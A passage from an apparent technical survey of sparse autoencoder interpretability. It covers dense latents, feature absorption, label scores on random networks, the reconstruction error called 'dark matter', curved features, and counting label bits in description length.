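Researchers still disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small, highly predictive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the overlap between directions. An adversary can combine many faint traces of other features until the network responds as if the target feature were present. Overlap less readily explains why a new classifier can learn from the changed images,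 unless different networks arrange their features in similar ways. Both kinds of explanation may be needed, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that the useful patterns also occur in medical data.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

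Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a useful but inscrutable pattern may be an artifact, which the processing introduces but which still carries information, rather than a real property of the objects or noise. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where a light source is and how bright it is, although there was no flare in the scene. Engineers also often approximate a signal by adding up waves, and the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot reliably marks the jump but gives the wrong value for the signal.

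Usefulness alone doesn't show that a pattern is a property of the thing it predicts. When Buckner cycled through a certain forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees regularly brought on a visual migraine. In that period, the jagged pattern in Buckner's vision perfectly predicted being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of color receptor, so plumage that looks plain to most people may have strong contrasts for them, and those contrasts can explain why a mating display succeeds. Whether a pattern counts as an artifact also depends partly on the purpose. Lens flares are usually unwanted, but the director of a *Star Trek* film added them deliberately.

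Buckner therefore suggests tracing what causes each kind of pattern, checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and intervening on it to see whether anything else changes. The second check gives mixed results for the non-robust image features. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with other designs could learn from them, but Li and colleagues found that the features were much less useful under other kinds of training.

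The same checks apply to sparse autoencoders, which are also a form of processing. A latent that helps reconstruct activations may correspond to something in the network, or it may be a by-product of how the autoencoder divides activations up.

### Latents that are active on much of the text

Most latents are active on few tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers have found these dense latents hard to label because the passages that activate them seem to have little in common. Some suspected that dense latents were a training artifact and added penalties to get rid of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B, counting a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

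In one experiment, researchers removed from a network's activations all the directions that an SAE's dense latents used, and a new SAE trained on what remained developed far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still developed many dense ones. Dense latents also persisted with longer training. These results indicate that the density comes from the network's activations, although they don't show that each dense latent corresponds to one feature.

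Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite dictionary vectors. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. A labeler who examines the two separately may miss the simple quantity they represent together.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latents:

- **Position latents** track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. A network needs such information at every token, for example to predict when a sentence will end.
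- **Meaningful-word latents** respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than to words like "the" or "in".
- **Alphabet latents** raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 next tokens it affected most began with R.
- **Nullspace latents** lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing some of them changed the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the network spreads its predictions across tokens.
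- **Principal-component latents** rebuild the direction along which activations vary most, and have no obvious meaning.

Sun and colleagues removed the directions of nullspace latents one at a time. Removing the pair with the strongest effect lowered the output's entropy, meaning the network spread its predictions less widely. The effect was much smaller when they also froze the step that rescales activations, which suggests that the network uses this direction to adjust its confidence through rescaling. They did not report how much removing dense latents increases the network's prediction error.

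Context-binding latents are the hardest group to label. In one text, a pair of opposite latents appeared to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair appeared to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the network's activations toward one latent or the other and used a language model to classify which latent's passages the output resembled. For the pairs where this worked best, the language model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

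These latents may work like a temporary variable that holds whatever the current passage is about. Their meaning would then depend on context, which would violate independent additivity, the assumption that people can understand each latent separately. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent instead has one fixed but very abstract meaning.

They explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. Others may span the right subspace without matching the directions the network uses. When several latents are active together most of the time, sparsity does little to favor one set of directions over another.

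### The letter latent that skips some words

Sparsity can also make a latent harder to name. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that appear to respond to the first letter of a word. A latent for "starts with S" may activate on most such words but not on a few particular ones, because a more specific latent activates on those instead. They call this feature absorption.

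A made-up example shows why training rewards this. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "she" by a perpendicular direction *w*, both of length one. The activation is *s* for most words with S and *s* + *w* for "she". Two dictionaries can rebuild these activations exactly:

1. The first contains *s* and *w*. For "she", both latents are active with a value of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
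2. The second contains *s* and the combined vector (*s* + *w*)/√2. For "she", only the combined latent is active, with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

The penalties are the same for all other words that start with S, so training favors the second dictionary. Its letter latent must be zero on "she", and the encoder can do this by measuring the activation along *s* − *w*, which gives 1 for most words that start with S and exactly 0 for "she". If this happens with many words, the latent's full description becomes "starts with S, except for these words", followed by an arbitrary list.

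The standard labeling procedure can easily miss the problem because the labeler sees none of the exceptions. The label "starts with S" then seems correct, and a detection test reveals the error only if its sample of inactive passages happens to include the absorbed words.

Chanin and colleagues first found the latents that stood for each letter, using simple classifiers restricted to a few latents. They then measured how often other latents had absorbed the letter. In SAEs for Gemma 2, absorption rates were higher when the dictionary was wider and fewer latents were active. Both changes are ways of describing each activation with fewer latents, so increasing sparsity made the labels on the letter latents less accurate.

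Absorption reduces L0, but it does not always give the shortest description. Suppose that 10% of tokens start with S and that "she" makes up 1% of all tokens. With separate codes for each latent, the first dictionary needs 0.550 bits per token to specify which latents are active, and the second needs 0.517. But the first dictionary can also use a tree, like the one for birds and animals, in which the sender specifies whether the word is "she" only if it starts with S. This takes 0.516 bits and leaves the letter latent without exceptions. The latents' values add no bits in this example because they never vary. The exception list therefore results from penalizing active latents rather than from minimizing description length.

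The algebra also suggests a remedy, which is to make the encoder and decoder use the same vector for each latent. The letter latent must then measure the activation along *s*, so it also responds to "she". *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that tying the weights in this way can prevent absorption. Another design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. A small dictionary has no room for a separate "she" latent, so its letter latent has to cover the word. According to *HiPACE* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs outperformed other designs on a benchmark that includes absorption among its tests, when a moderate number of latents were active.

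### Good labels for untrained networks

The opposite mismatch, labels without learned structure, appears in networks with random parameters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, and on the models before training. They used a language model to label 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

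In the larger models, label scores were similar for random and trained networks. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. Label scores then fell almost to chance. The scores therefore measured a consistent relation between text and latents, which can exist without training.

A random network gives the same token the same starting vector every time, and its random layers don't erase the difference between tokens. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with an input *x* that is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The dictionary vectors change, but the sparse features *z* stay the same, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make inputs look sparser, but they left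 open which effect matters more.

In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random networks, many latents in later layers still responded to only one token or a few. A latent for a single word is very easy to label, and it helps compress the activations because the word keeps recurring. It therefore meets both criteria, but it reflects the text more than anything the network has learned.

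In earlier work, however, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer network from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smaller models, and other earlier research found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual in having concepts that are both meaningful and rare, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. They claim only that a high average label score is not enough to show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

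Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They used trained language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction during training. The labels for this SAE scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

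That restriction still leaves plenty of room for learning. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, and these activations have 2,304 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines which passages activate a latent and therefore what its label should be.

Freezing the encoder's directions at random values is a harder test of the labels. About 30% of latents still had label scores above 0.7, though this is far short of a fully trained SAE. The experiments support Korznikov and colleagues' warning that standard measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but they give less support to the idea that random latents are as legible as trained ones.

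### A test for false discoveries

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain many that match a given concept by chance. Knockoffs are a statistical method for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied them to latents that might carry information about sentiment.

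The method creates a fake partner for every latent. The fakes have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents but no connection of their own to the labels. Here, the labels marked 4,096 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. A classifier then uses the real and fake latents together to predict the labels. If a latent carries information about sentiment, the classifier should give it much more weight than its fake partner. The method uses the cases in which a fake gets more weight to estimate how often a real latent gets more weight by luck, and sets its threshold for selecting latents accordingly.

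Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M. Of these, 129 passed with a target of at most 10% false discoveries, so about 13 of the 129 might be false. Seven of the ten strongest were active on more than half of the inputs, which fits the finding that frequently active latents can carry useful information.

The test can't show that the other 383 latents are noise or spurious correlations, which is how Enkhbayar describes them. A latent for Arabic script would fail a test about English movie reviews and still be a good feature. A latent could also fail because other latents already supply the same information about sentiment, much like a dispensable pattern in Suñé and Martínez's sense. The guarantee is approximate because Enkhbayar generated the fakes as if latent values followed a bell curve, whereas most SAE latents are exactly zero most of the time.

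The test also requires a known concept, because it compares latents with labels that people supplied. It can support the claim that a latent is related to sentiment, but a latent for an unnamed concept would have no labels to match.

### Why a latent may have no name

A latent can lack a good label because no reader has the concept, because the labeling method failed, or because the latent is a poor cut of a feature that people could understand. These explanations predict different observations:

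| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| No reader has the concept | Different SAEs find the latent and changing it has consistent effects, but readers can't recognize new cases even after studying many examples |
| The labeling method failed | Readers can recognize new cases from examples, or the latent's effect on the output is easy to describe, although its label scores badly |
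| The latent is a poor cut | Another dictionary of equal accuracy and no greater description length replaces it with latents that people can label |

Labeling failures are the easiest to check. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, proposes scoring latents without first writing labels, because the usual score mixes the quality of the label with that of the latent. For example, a reader could try to pick out the one passage in a set that doesn't activate a latent. If readers can do this for a latent whose label scores poorly, they have grasped something that the label missed.

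Looking at what a latent does also helps. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read the effects of latents directly from the weights of the SAE and the network. They tested whether each latent promotes a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed, though this figure depends on the thresholds they chose. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a latent that had passed changed the predicted token's score more than removing a comparable latent did.

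A latent that fails that test can still be meaningful. Liu and Deng point out that a latent can direct attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, without matching any recognizable token. A label based on the surrounding text would not describe that role. The alphabet latents are a milder case, since the next token explains them better than the current one.

We can tell that a dictionary divides activations poorly only by comparing it with another dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives an example in which activations lie on a circle. An SAE can slightly reduce its loss by covering the circle with many latents, each active on a small arc. A single arc might be hard to name even if the whole circle had a simple meaning, such as the day of the year.

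Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while finding few of the directions they were built from. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents each. When all the directions were equally common, three designs recovered about two-thirds of the variance, but one of those three found only 3 directions. The Top-k design found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, Top-k found 43% and the other three designs found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. Even if all 3,200 directions had simple names, most latents in the SAEs that failed to find them would have been hard to label.

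The hardest explanation to establish is that no reader has the concept, since a failure to teach it may only mean that the lesson was poor. The chess experiments with AlphaZero's concepts suggest that better evidence would be showing that another network can learn the concept from examples but well-trained people can't. The latent should also pass Buckner's checks by appearing under different training methods and changing the output predictably when researchers alter it.

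Context-binding latents show why researchers need more than one of these tests. Readers can identify what such a latent responds to within one text but not across texts, which could mean either that the labeling failed or that the concept is alien to humans. If the latent is a temporary variable, it should respond to the new topic whenever researchers change the subject of a passage. A short rule such as "the current topic" could then replace a long list of unrelated labels.

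## The part of activations that no dictionary explains

Every sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of each activation from the latents in its dictionary. That part is an obvious place to look for regularities that have short codes but that people have no words for. It could instead contain ordinary concepts that the dictionary had no room for, or nothing that a short code could capture.

### From rare features to reconstruction error

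The term "dark matter" comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in its language model Claude, including some for neighborhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in those neighborhoods, each of which presumably has at least a hundred such places. Olah inferred that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, most of them very rare in text. Features below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to find, in which case researchers would know them only by their influence, as astronomers know dark matter.

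Later work uses the term for everything in an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A missing feature for a single coffee shop adds almost nothing to this error, because text rarely mentions the shop, but a very large number of such features could add a lot. The error can also come from common features that the SAE represents badly.

### An error that levels off

The first sign that bigger dictionaries might not remove the error came from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained Top-k SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. The error fell as the dictionaries grew, but a formula fitted the results much better when it included a constant:

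$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here *n* is the number of latents in the dictionary, *k* is the number active at once, and *L* is the fraction of variance unexplained. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and *B* is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. With the published values, *B* is about 20% of the variance when 32 latents are active and 18% when 128 are. For 16 million latents with 32 active, the formula gives a total error of about 30%, of which only 10 points would shrink if the dictionary grew further. Halving those 10 points would take a dictionary about 70 times larger.

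Gao and colleagues were unsure whether there should be a floor. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Whatever the residue is, GPT-4's performance depends on it. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the largest SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

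However, the floor applies only to dictionaries of a size that people can train. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, because it would have an entry for every direction. They call such a dictionary structureless and uninteresting. It resembles the dictionary with one entry for every collected activation, which saved nothing once the count included its decoder.

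### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of 329 published SAEs for three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This gave about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

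They first tried to predict the size of the error from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. This prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in error size. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

They then tried to predict the error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix *M*. The predictions explained 15% to 72% of the variance, averaged over the numbers in the vector. This divides the error into two parts:

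$$x - \hat{x} = Mx + r(x)$$

The predictable part, *Mx*, is the linear error, and the remainder, *r*(*x*), is the nonlinear error.

A made-up example shows why this split might be informative. Suppose each activation is a sum of two perpendicular directions, *p* and *q*, in varying strengths, and the dictionary contains only *p*. The error is the part of the activation along *q*, and a matrix can extract that part exactly, so a missing feature appears as linear error. If the dictionary instead contains both directions but the encoder ignores *q* when its strength is below 1, the error grows with the strength of *q* up to 1 and then drops to zero. No matrix can reproduce that drop, so an SAE's mistakes with a feature it has learned can appear as nonlinear error.

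As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank, as one would expect if the larger SAEs were learning missing features. In the two middle layers with the most published SAEs, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of total variance. In four other layers it fell somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. Engels and colleagues also kept each SAE's dictionary but used a slower search to choose better latent values for every activation. The search reduced total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of that error.

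*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, points out that "nonlinear error" is only what a linear prediction misses and need not consist of nonlinear features. The linear error need not consist of interpretable features either.

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

- features that the SAE has not learned;
- a dense component, which no small set of directions can represent;
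- error that the SAE introduces by getting its learned features slightly wrong.

To test this account, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, ran them through the SAE again, and added known amounts of noise to the activations and to the SAE's output. The output noise appeared mainly as nonlinear error, with a correlation of 0.90. The activation noise correlated at 0.98 with their estimate of the dense component, the linear error that larger dictionaries fail to remove. They therefore suspect that nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE, in which case much of it is not evidence of anything hidden in the network.

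### How legible the error is

The most direct evidence about legibility comes from new SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on the two kinds of error. The original SAE had about 16,000 latents for the middle of Gemma 2 9B, and its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The new SAE for nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 1,000 random latents from each new SAE, and the labels were scored by detection. Labels for the nonlinear error latents scored about 5 percentage points lower.

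This gap is small. For comparison, the labels for Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE scored 40 points above guessing. If nonlinear error consisted mostly of regularities that people cannot name, we would expect labels for nonlinear error to score much worse than labels for linear error.

These scores don't establish that the error is legible, though. Each new SAE explained less than half of the variance in its training data, and the scores cover only that part. The original SAE's reconstruction also linearly predicts about half of the variance in the nonlinear error, so some of the new latents may track concepts that the original dictionary already contained. The comparison covers only one layer of one model, and this kind of label score can be high even for networks with random parameters.

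Both kinds of error affect the network's output. Engels and colleagues added each back to the SAE's reconstruction, inserted the result into Gemma 2 9B and measured how much the predictions improved. The improvement was roughly proportional to the size of the restored part, though the effect may have been slightly larger for linear error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes another experiment, in which researchers traced how the input influenced the output of an 18-layer model through 10 million latents. About 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through the parts that the latents had missed.

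### One direction that hides the rest

The fraction of variance explained can make the residue look much smaller than it is. Some tokens produce massive activations, in which a few of the activation's numbers are extremely large. Networks use these values to direct attention to particular tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that they can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

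Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Both figures can hold because the variance outside that direction is only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of that is about 0.04%. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

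This is a problem for comparing description lengths at equal accuracy. A message that gave only one number per activation, its position along the dominant direction, would explain about 99.89% of the variance in Qwen. If the tolerance ε were 1% of the total variance, this message would be acceptable, and no SAE with dozens of active latents could give a description as short. But the message would leave out nearly all the information the network had computed about the text. For such models, it is better to base ε on the network's predictions.

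This problem has little effect on the results of Engels and colleagues. Delisle and Tan report that in the published SAE families Engels and colleagues used, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total error.

The dominant direction also affects which latents an SAE learns. A Top-k SAE can build the same direction from many combinations of latents, and each training run may produce a different one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the greatest effect on the network's predictions had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction in three of the models. Like the dense latents that follow the main direction of variation, these latents have little connection to any particular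 topic.

Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. This reduced the error outside the direction by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Label scores for the most important latents rose in GPT-2, Qwen and all three Pythia models they evaluated, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

### Curved features

An SAE may also fail because its dictionary doesn't suit the shape of a feature. A feature manifold is a feature that varies continuously along a curve or surface, such as the days of the week arranged around a circle. Anthropic suggests that a network that represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday probably has one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones.

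Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and only one latent can be active at a time. The best reconstruction leaves 5.0% of the variance unexplained with eight evenly spaced dictionary vectors and 1.3% with 16, and no finite number of vectors removes the error entirely. If two latents can be active, four vectors (two perpendicular directions and their opposites) reconstruct every point exactly. A curved feature therefore leaves an error only when too few latents can be active at once to reconstruct it.

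The error also falls more slowly when the shape has more dimensions. If one latent covers each patch of an *m*-dimensional surface, the error with *n* latents is roughly proportional to $n^{-2/m}$. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to a quarter for a curve, but halving the error for a ten-dimensional surface takes 32 times as many latents.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for such effects in 844 published SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured how many dimensions the activations have locally and how strongly the activations curve away from a flat surface. Enlarging the dictionary reduced the error less in layers with more curved activations. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew.

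Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in these models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied independently. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, accounting for 51% of the variation, compared with 23% for dimension. SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. In the real models, only six layers had SAEs in enough sizes to estimate an error floor, but the more curved layers had higher floors in both models.

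Curved features can also keep an SAE from learning rare ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* assumes that the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that *n* latents reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. If β is smaller than α, an SAE lowers its loss more by covering common features in finer detail than by learning new ones. The number of features it finds then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where *N* is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

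Whether this happens in real networks is unclear. When the researchers used artificial manifolds whose strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from using more. However, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs do cover curved concepts with latents for specific values, dividing some parts more finely than necessary and representing others several times over.

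### Four readings of the residue

The residue could be rare features, structure of the wrong shape, noise, or regularities without human names. These readings are compatible with one another, since each could be true of a different part, but they make different predictions:

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | The residue shrinks when the dictionary grows or the training text is more specialized, and new latents trained on it are easy to label |
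| Structure of the wrong shape for a sparse sum | The residue is larger where activations are more curved, and a decoder with suitable shapes reduces it without using more bits |
| Noise | No other code describes the residue in appreciably fewer bits |
| Regularities without human names | Another code shortens the description and finds the same units in separate training runs, but people cannot recognize new cases even after studying examples |

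There is good evidence that rare features are part of what dictionaries leave unexplained. Linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, and specialized training has a similar effect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. The specialized SAEs left less error, and a smaller share of it was linear. This suggests that the general SAEs lacked room for medical concepts, but rare features are unlikely to be the whole explanation because nonlinear error remained.

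The results on curvature support the view that dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained because their units have the wrong shape, although the evidence from real networks is correlational. A more direct test is to change the shape of the units and compare how many bits each dictionary needs for the same accuracy. Fel and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared blocks with single directions, and their results suggest that blocks can compactly describe some of what single directions describe inefficiently.

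Noise is harder to test for. A network computes its activations from the text, so noise here means variation that no short code can capture, rather than randomness. The residue could be noise in this sense and still affect predictions, because the network could depend on details that can't be compressed. Engels and colleagues found that the SAE reconstructions of the components feeding into a layer predicted between 4% and 14% of that layer's nonlinear error, so at least some of the error has structure. The residue could also include error that the SAE itself introduces, and one sign of this would be a residue that changes between training runs.

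The case for regularities without names is the weakest so far. It rests mainly on the 5-point gap in label scores, which could have other explanations, such as poorer latents. None of these experiments tried to teach people to recognize patterns in the residue from examples, as the chess researchers did with AlphaZero's concepts. Text descriptions of activations also leave a residue, so using them instead of a dictionary would not settle the question either.

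### Unexplained does not mean incompressible or unnameable

The Qwen results are a clear case in which a slightly different code could compress part of the activations that the original SAE had failed to explain. Delisle and Tan repeated their correction with the same total of 64 numbers as the standard SAE, using one for the dominant direction and 63 for latents. This kept 99.4% of the improvement, so it removed about a third of the error outside that direction without any extra numbers to transmit. If each number takes the same number of bits, the message is about 14 bits shorter, because the receiver already knows which direction the separate number belongs to.

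Linear error is not automatically another such case, because the matrix predicts the error from the full activation, which the receiver does not have. To shorten the message, the sender would have to find a few numbers that capture most of the linear error. Failing to find a shorter code does not prove that the residue is incompressible.

Olah's coffee shop example shows that a feature can be missing from a dictionary and still be easy to name. A legible feature may even save too few bits to justify an entry. A dictionary vector for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, which take 18,432 bits at 8 bits each. Suppose a latent for one coffee shop would save 20 bits every time the text mentioned the shop. The entry would shorten the total code only if the shop came up at least 922 times. With 500 mentions in the whole text, the shortest code would leave the latent out, although anyone in the neighborhood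 could say what it meant.

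## Charging for the words that describe features

The dictionary entry for one coffee shop took 18,432 bits, all for its vector, because the words naming the shop weren't counted. If a label added 104 bits, the entry would need 927 mentions instead of 922 to save more bits than it used. The difference is small, but it suggests a way to combine compressibility and legibility. If researchers counted the words that describe a dictionary along with its numbers, a dictionary that people could describe briefly would have a shorter total description than an equally compact one that needed more words.

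### The missing step

Ayonrinde and colleagues define an explanation as a statement, typically in natural language, that gives some information about a phenomenon. In a footnote, they then treat latent values and dictionary vectors as explanations themselves, though they concede that, technically, someone would still have to interpret the latents to get a statement in words. Their 1,405 bits for a GPT-2 activation therefore cover only a list of numbered latents and their values, and the figure does not depend on how long the latents' labels are or whether they have any.

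Ayonrinde and colleagues work only on the first of three stages of mechanistic interpretability set out in *Sparsify*, an earlier research agenda by their coauthor Sharkey (2024). In this stage, mathematical description, researchers break the network into unlabeled parts, such as directions. In the second, semantic description, they describe what each part does. In the third, validation, they test whether these descriptions predict the network's behavior. For example, if a latent represents the gender of nouns, removing it should leave the network unable to choose the right definite article.

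Sharkey wants mathematical and semantic descriptions to be both accurate and short, and measures the length of a semantic description by the number of words or concepts it needs. Polysemantic neurons need long semantic descriptions. But SAE training directly shortens only the mathematical description. Sharkey admits in the agenda that there is no formal reason to expect sparsity to shorten the semantic description too. The justification is that it appears to work, together with a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features. When readers of the post asked what an SAE makes shorter, Sharkey stressed that the descriptions were mathematical.

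Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities it mentions, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate it. Conciseness is its description length in bits,

$$DL(E) = |E|_B,$$

where *E* is the explanation and *B* is the background theory, which covers what people already accept. This definition fits a paragraph of English as well as it fits a list of numbers. When they apply it to SAEs, however, they take the explanation of an activation to be the natural-language account of its latents, and then measure its conciseness as the number of bits needed to describe the latents' values. The length of the text that a person would read still doesn't count. They call the choice of a simplicity measure for interpretability an open question.

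### Who has proposed counting labels

Sharkey's semantic description length is the plainest proposal, but a count of words or concepts is not yet a number of bits, and the agenda does not explain how to add it to the mathematical length. Gauderis and colleagues do have a formula for the total:

$$L(M, I) = L^{\text{rep}}(M) + L^{\text{int}}(M, I)$$

They separate the description length of a model *M*'s parts from that of an interpretation *I*, which relates those parts to human concepts. If the interpretation is just a list of labels, its description length is roughly the combined length of the labels.

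Gauderis and colleagues give a worked example that counts only the bits needed to specify the parts. A small classifier recognizes two animals and two colors. Specifying it as a single block takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three connected blocks reduces this to 1,824, and removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and color pathways reduces it to 1,744. They state that this last change does not make the parts harder to interpret, but they do not calculate how many bits the interpretation would take for any version. They leave description and validation to later work.

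Other researchers have measured or limited the length of text without counting it toward a dictionary's description length. In *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024), a language model makes predictions by following a written rule, and the paper suggests keeping the rule short as a form of minimum description length in natural language. The rule does not label part of a network. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* is mathematically closer. Its penalty for a dictionary entry does not grow with the number of times the entry is used. A penalty for each label would work similarly, but the paper's penalty applies to a vector.

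Researchers also disagree about what should have a short description. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that SAEs shorten the description of activations, while its own method shortens the description of the parameters that matter for an input. Both are proxies for a short description of the computation, which is what researchers ultimately want.

No published method appears to choose a dictionary by the total number of bits needed for its labels and activations.

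### What labels would cost

The effect of counting the bits in labels depends heavily on how often the sender has to send them. The following calculations are illustrations based on assumed figures, not published results. Suppose each of the 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 dictionary has an 80-character label, and English text takes 1.3 bits per character. Each label then takes 104 bits.

Eighty characters is a reasonable length for a label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of labeling latents from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Two standard methods produced English labels with median lengths of 55 and 139 characters. The third used a small formal language with expressions for exact strings, forms of a word, categories and contexts. Its labels had a median length of 41 characters and were about as accurate as the English ones.

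If the receiver keeps a glossary, the sender transmits each label only once. The whole glossary takes 2.6 million bits. Over a billion tokens, this adds 0.0026 bits per token to the 1,405, far less than even the 0.15 bits for the decoder. Doubling the number of labels would add another 0.0026. Counting each label once therefore can't change the ranking of two dictionaries unless they were practically tied.

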